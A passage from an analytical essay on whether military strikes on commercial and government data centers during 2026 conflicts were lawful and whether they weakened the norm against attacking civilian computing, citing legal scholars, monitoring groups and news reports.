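The defender also has a duty to take feasible precautions to protect its own civilians, for example by running military models in separate buildings. South Korea has a dedicated defense data center, and Amazon offers the Pentagon self-contained data center modules. *Data Centers at War* (Klonowska and Schmitt, 2026) stresses that peacetime decisions about where to put data centers may determine how much danger civilians face in a war. A government that moved military work out of commercial clusters would give up some flexibility,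 but an attacker would have much less legal excuse for striking those clusters.

### Did the 2026 strikes weaken the norm?

The strikes prompted much legal debate but few firm conclusions. The lawyer León Castellanos-Jankiewicz told The Intercept (2026) that legality depends on whether the facility is serving military operations at the time of the strike. Outsiders lacked this information about the Amazon sites, and Just Security concluded that no one could judge the strikes definitively without it. By October, *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) was examining the justifications that Russia and Ukraine had offered.

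Existing rules protect civilian data centers, but an attacker can claim that a center is in military use and no one can check the claim. Inverarity (2026), in *The world's internet infrastructure is under threat*, thinks existing protection is inadequate and calls for a new international legal framework. Such a framework would help most if it required states to keep military computing separate from civilian computing and let others verify that they had.

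In 2025, Wildeford and Delaney described missile strikes on data centers as beyond the pale. *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026), by CEOBS, a British group that monitors the environmental effects of war, cites a conservative count of 27 attacks by October 17, 2026. States had not always held back before 2025, since Microsoft reported that Russia had aimed cruise missiles at Ukrainian government data centers in 2022. But attacks on commercial sites have become much more common, and Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute told Euronews (2026) in March that more were very likely.

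Data centers may be becoming targets, as other infrastructure has. Hathaway, Khan and Revkin trace attacks on objects with both civilian and military uses to the 1991 Gulf War, when the American-led coalition bombed Iraq's electrical system and bridges. They find that the United States played a critical role in widening the range of such targets, including through its later strikes in Iraq and Syria.

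Iran and Russia have attacked data centers, but neither has openly rejected the legal rule against attacking civilian ones. Iranian media and the Russian Defense Ministry both said that the targets had served enemy forces, which is the kind of justification the law requires. Neither claimed a right to destroy civilian computing. These explanations may have been insincere, but they suggest that both governments still felt obliged to justify the attacks under the law.

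The strikes on data centers in the Gulf, Iran, Russia and Ukraine show that governments will attack data centers in a war. A Chinese or American leader considering a strike on the other's clusters could cite them as precedents, and would find the idea less shocking than in 2025. But none of these strikes was by one nuclear power on another, so they are poor evidence that a government would risk nuclear war to attack a data center.
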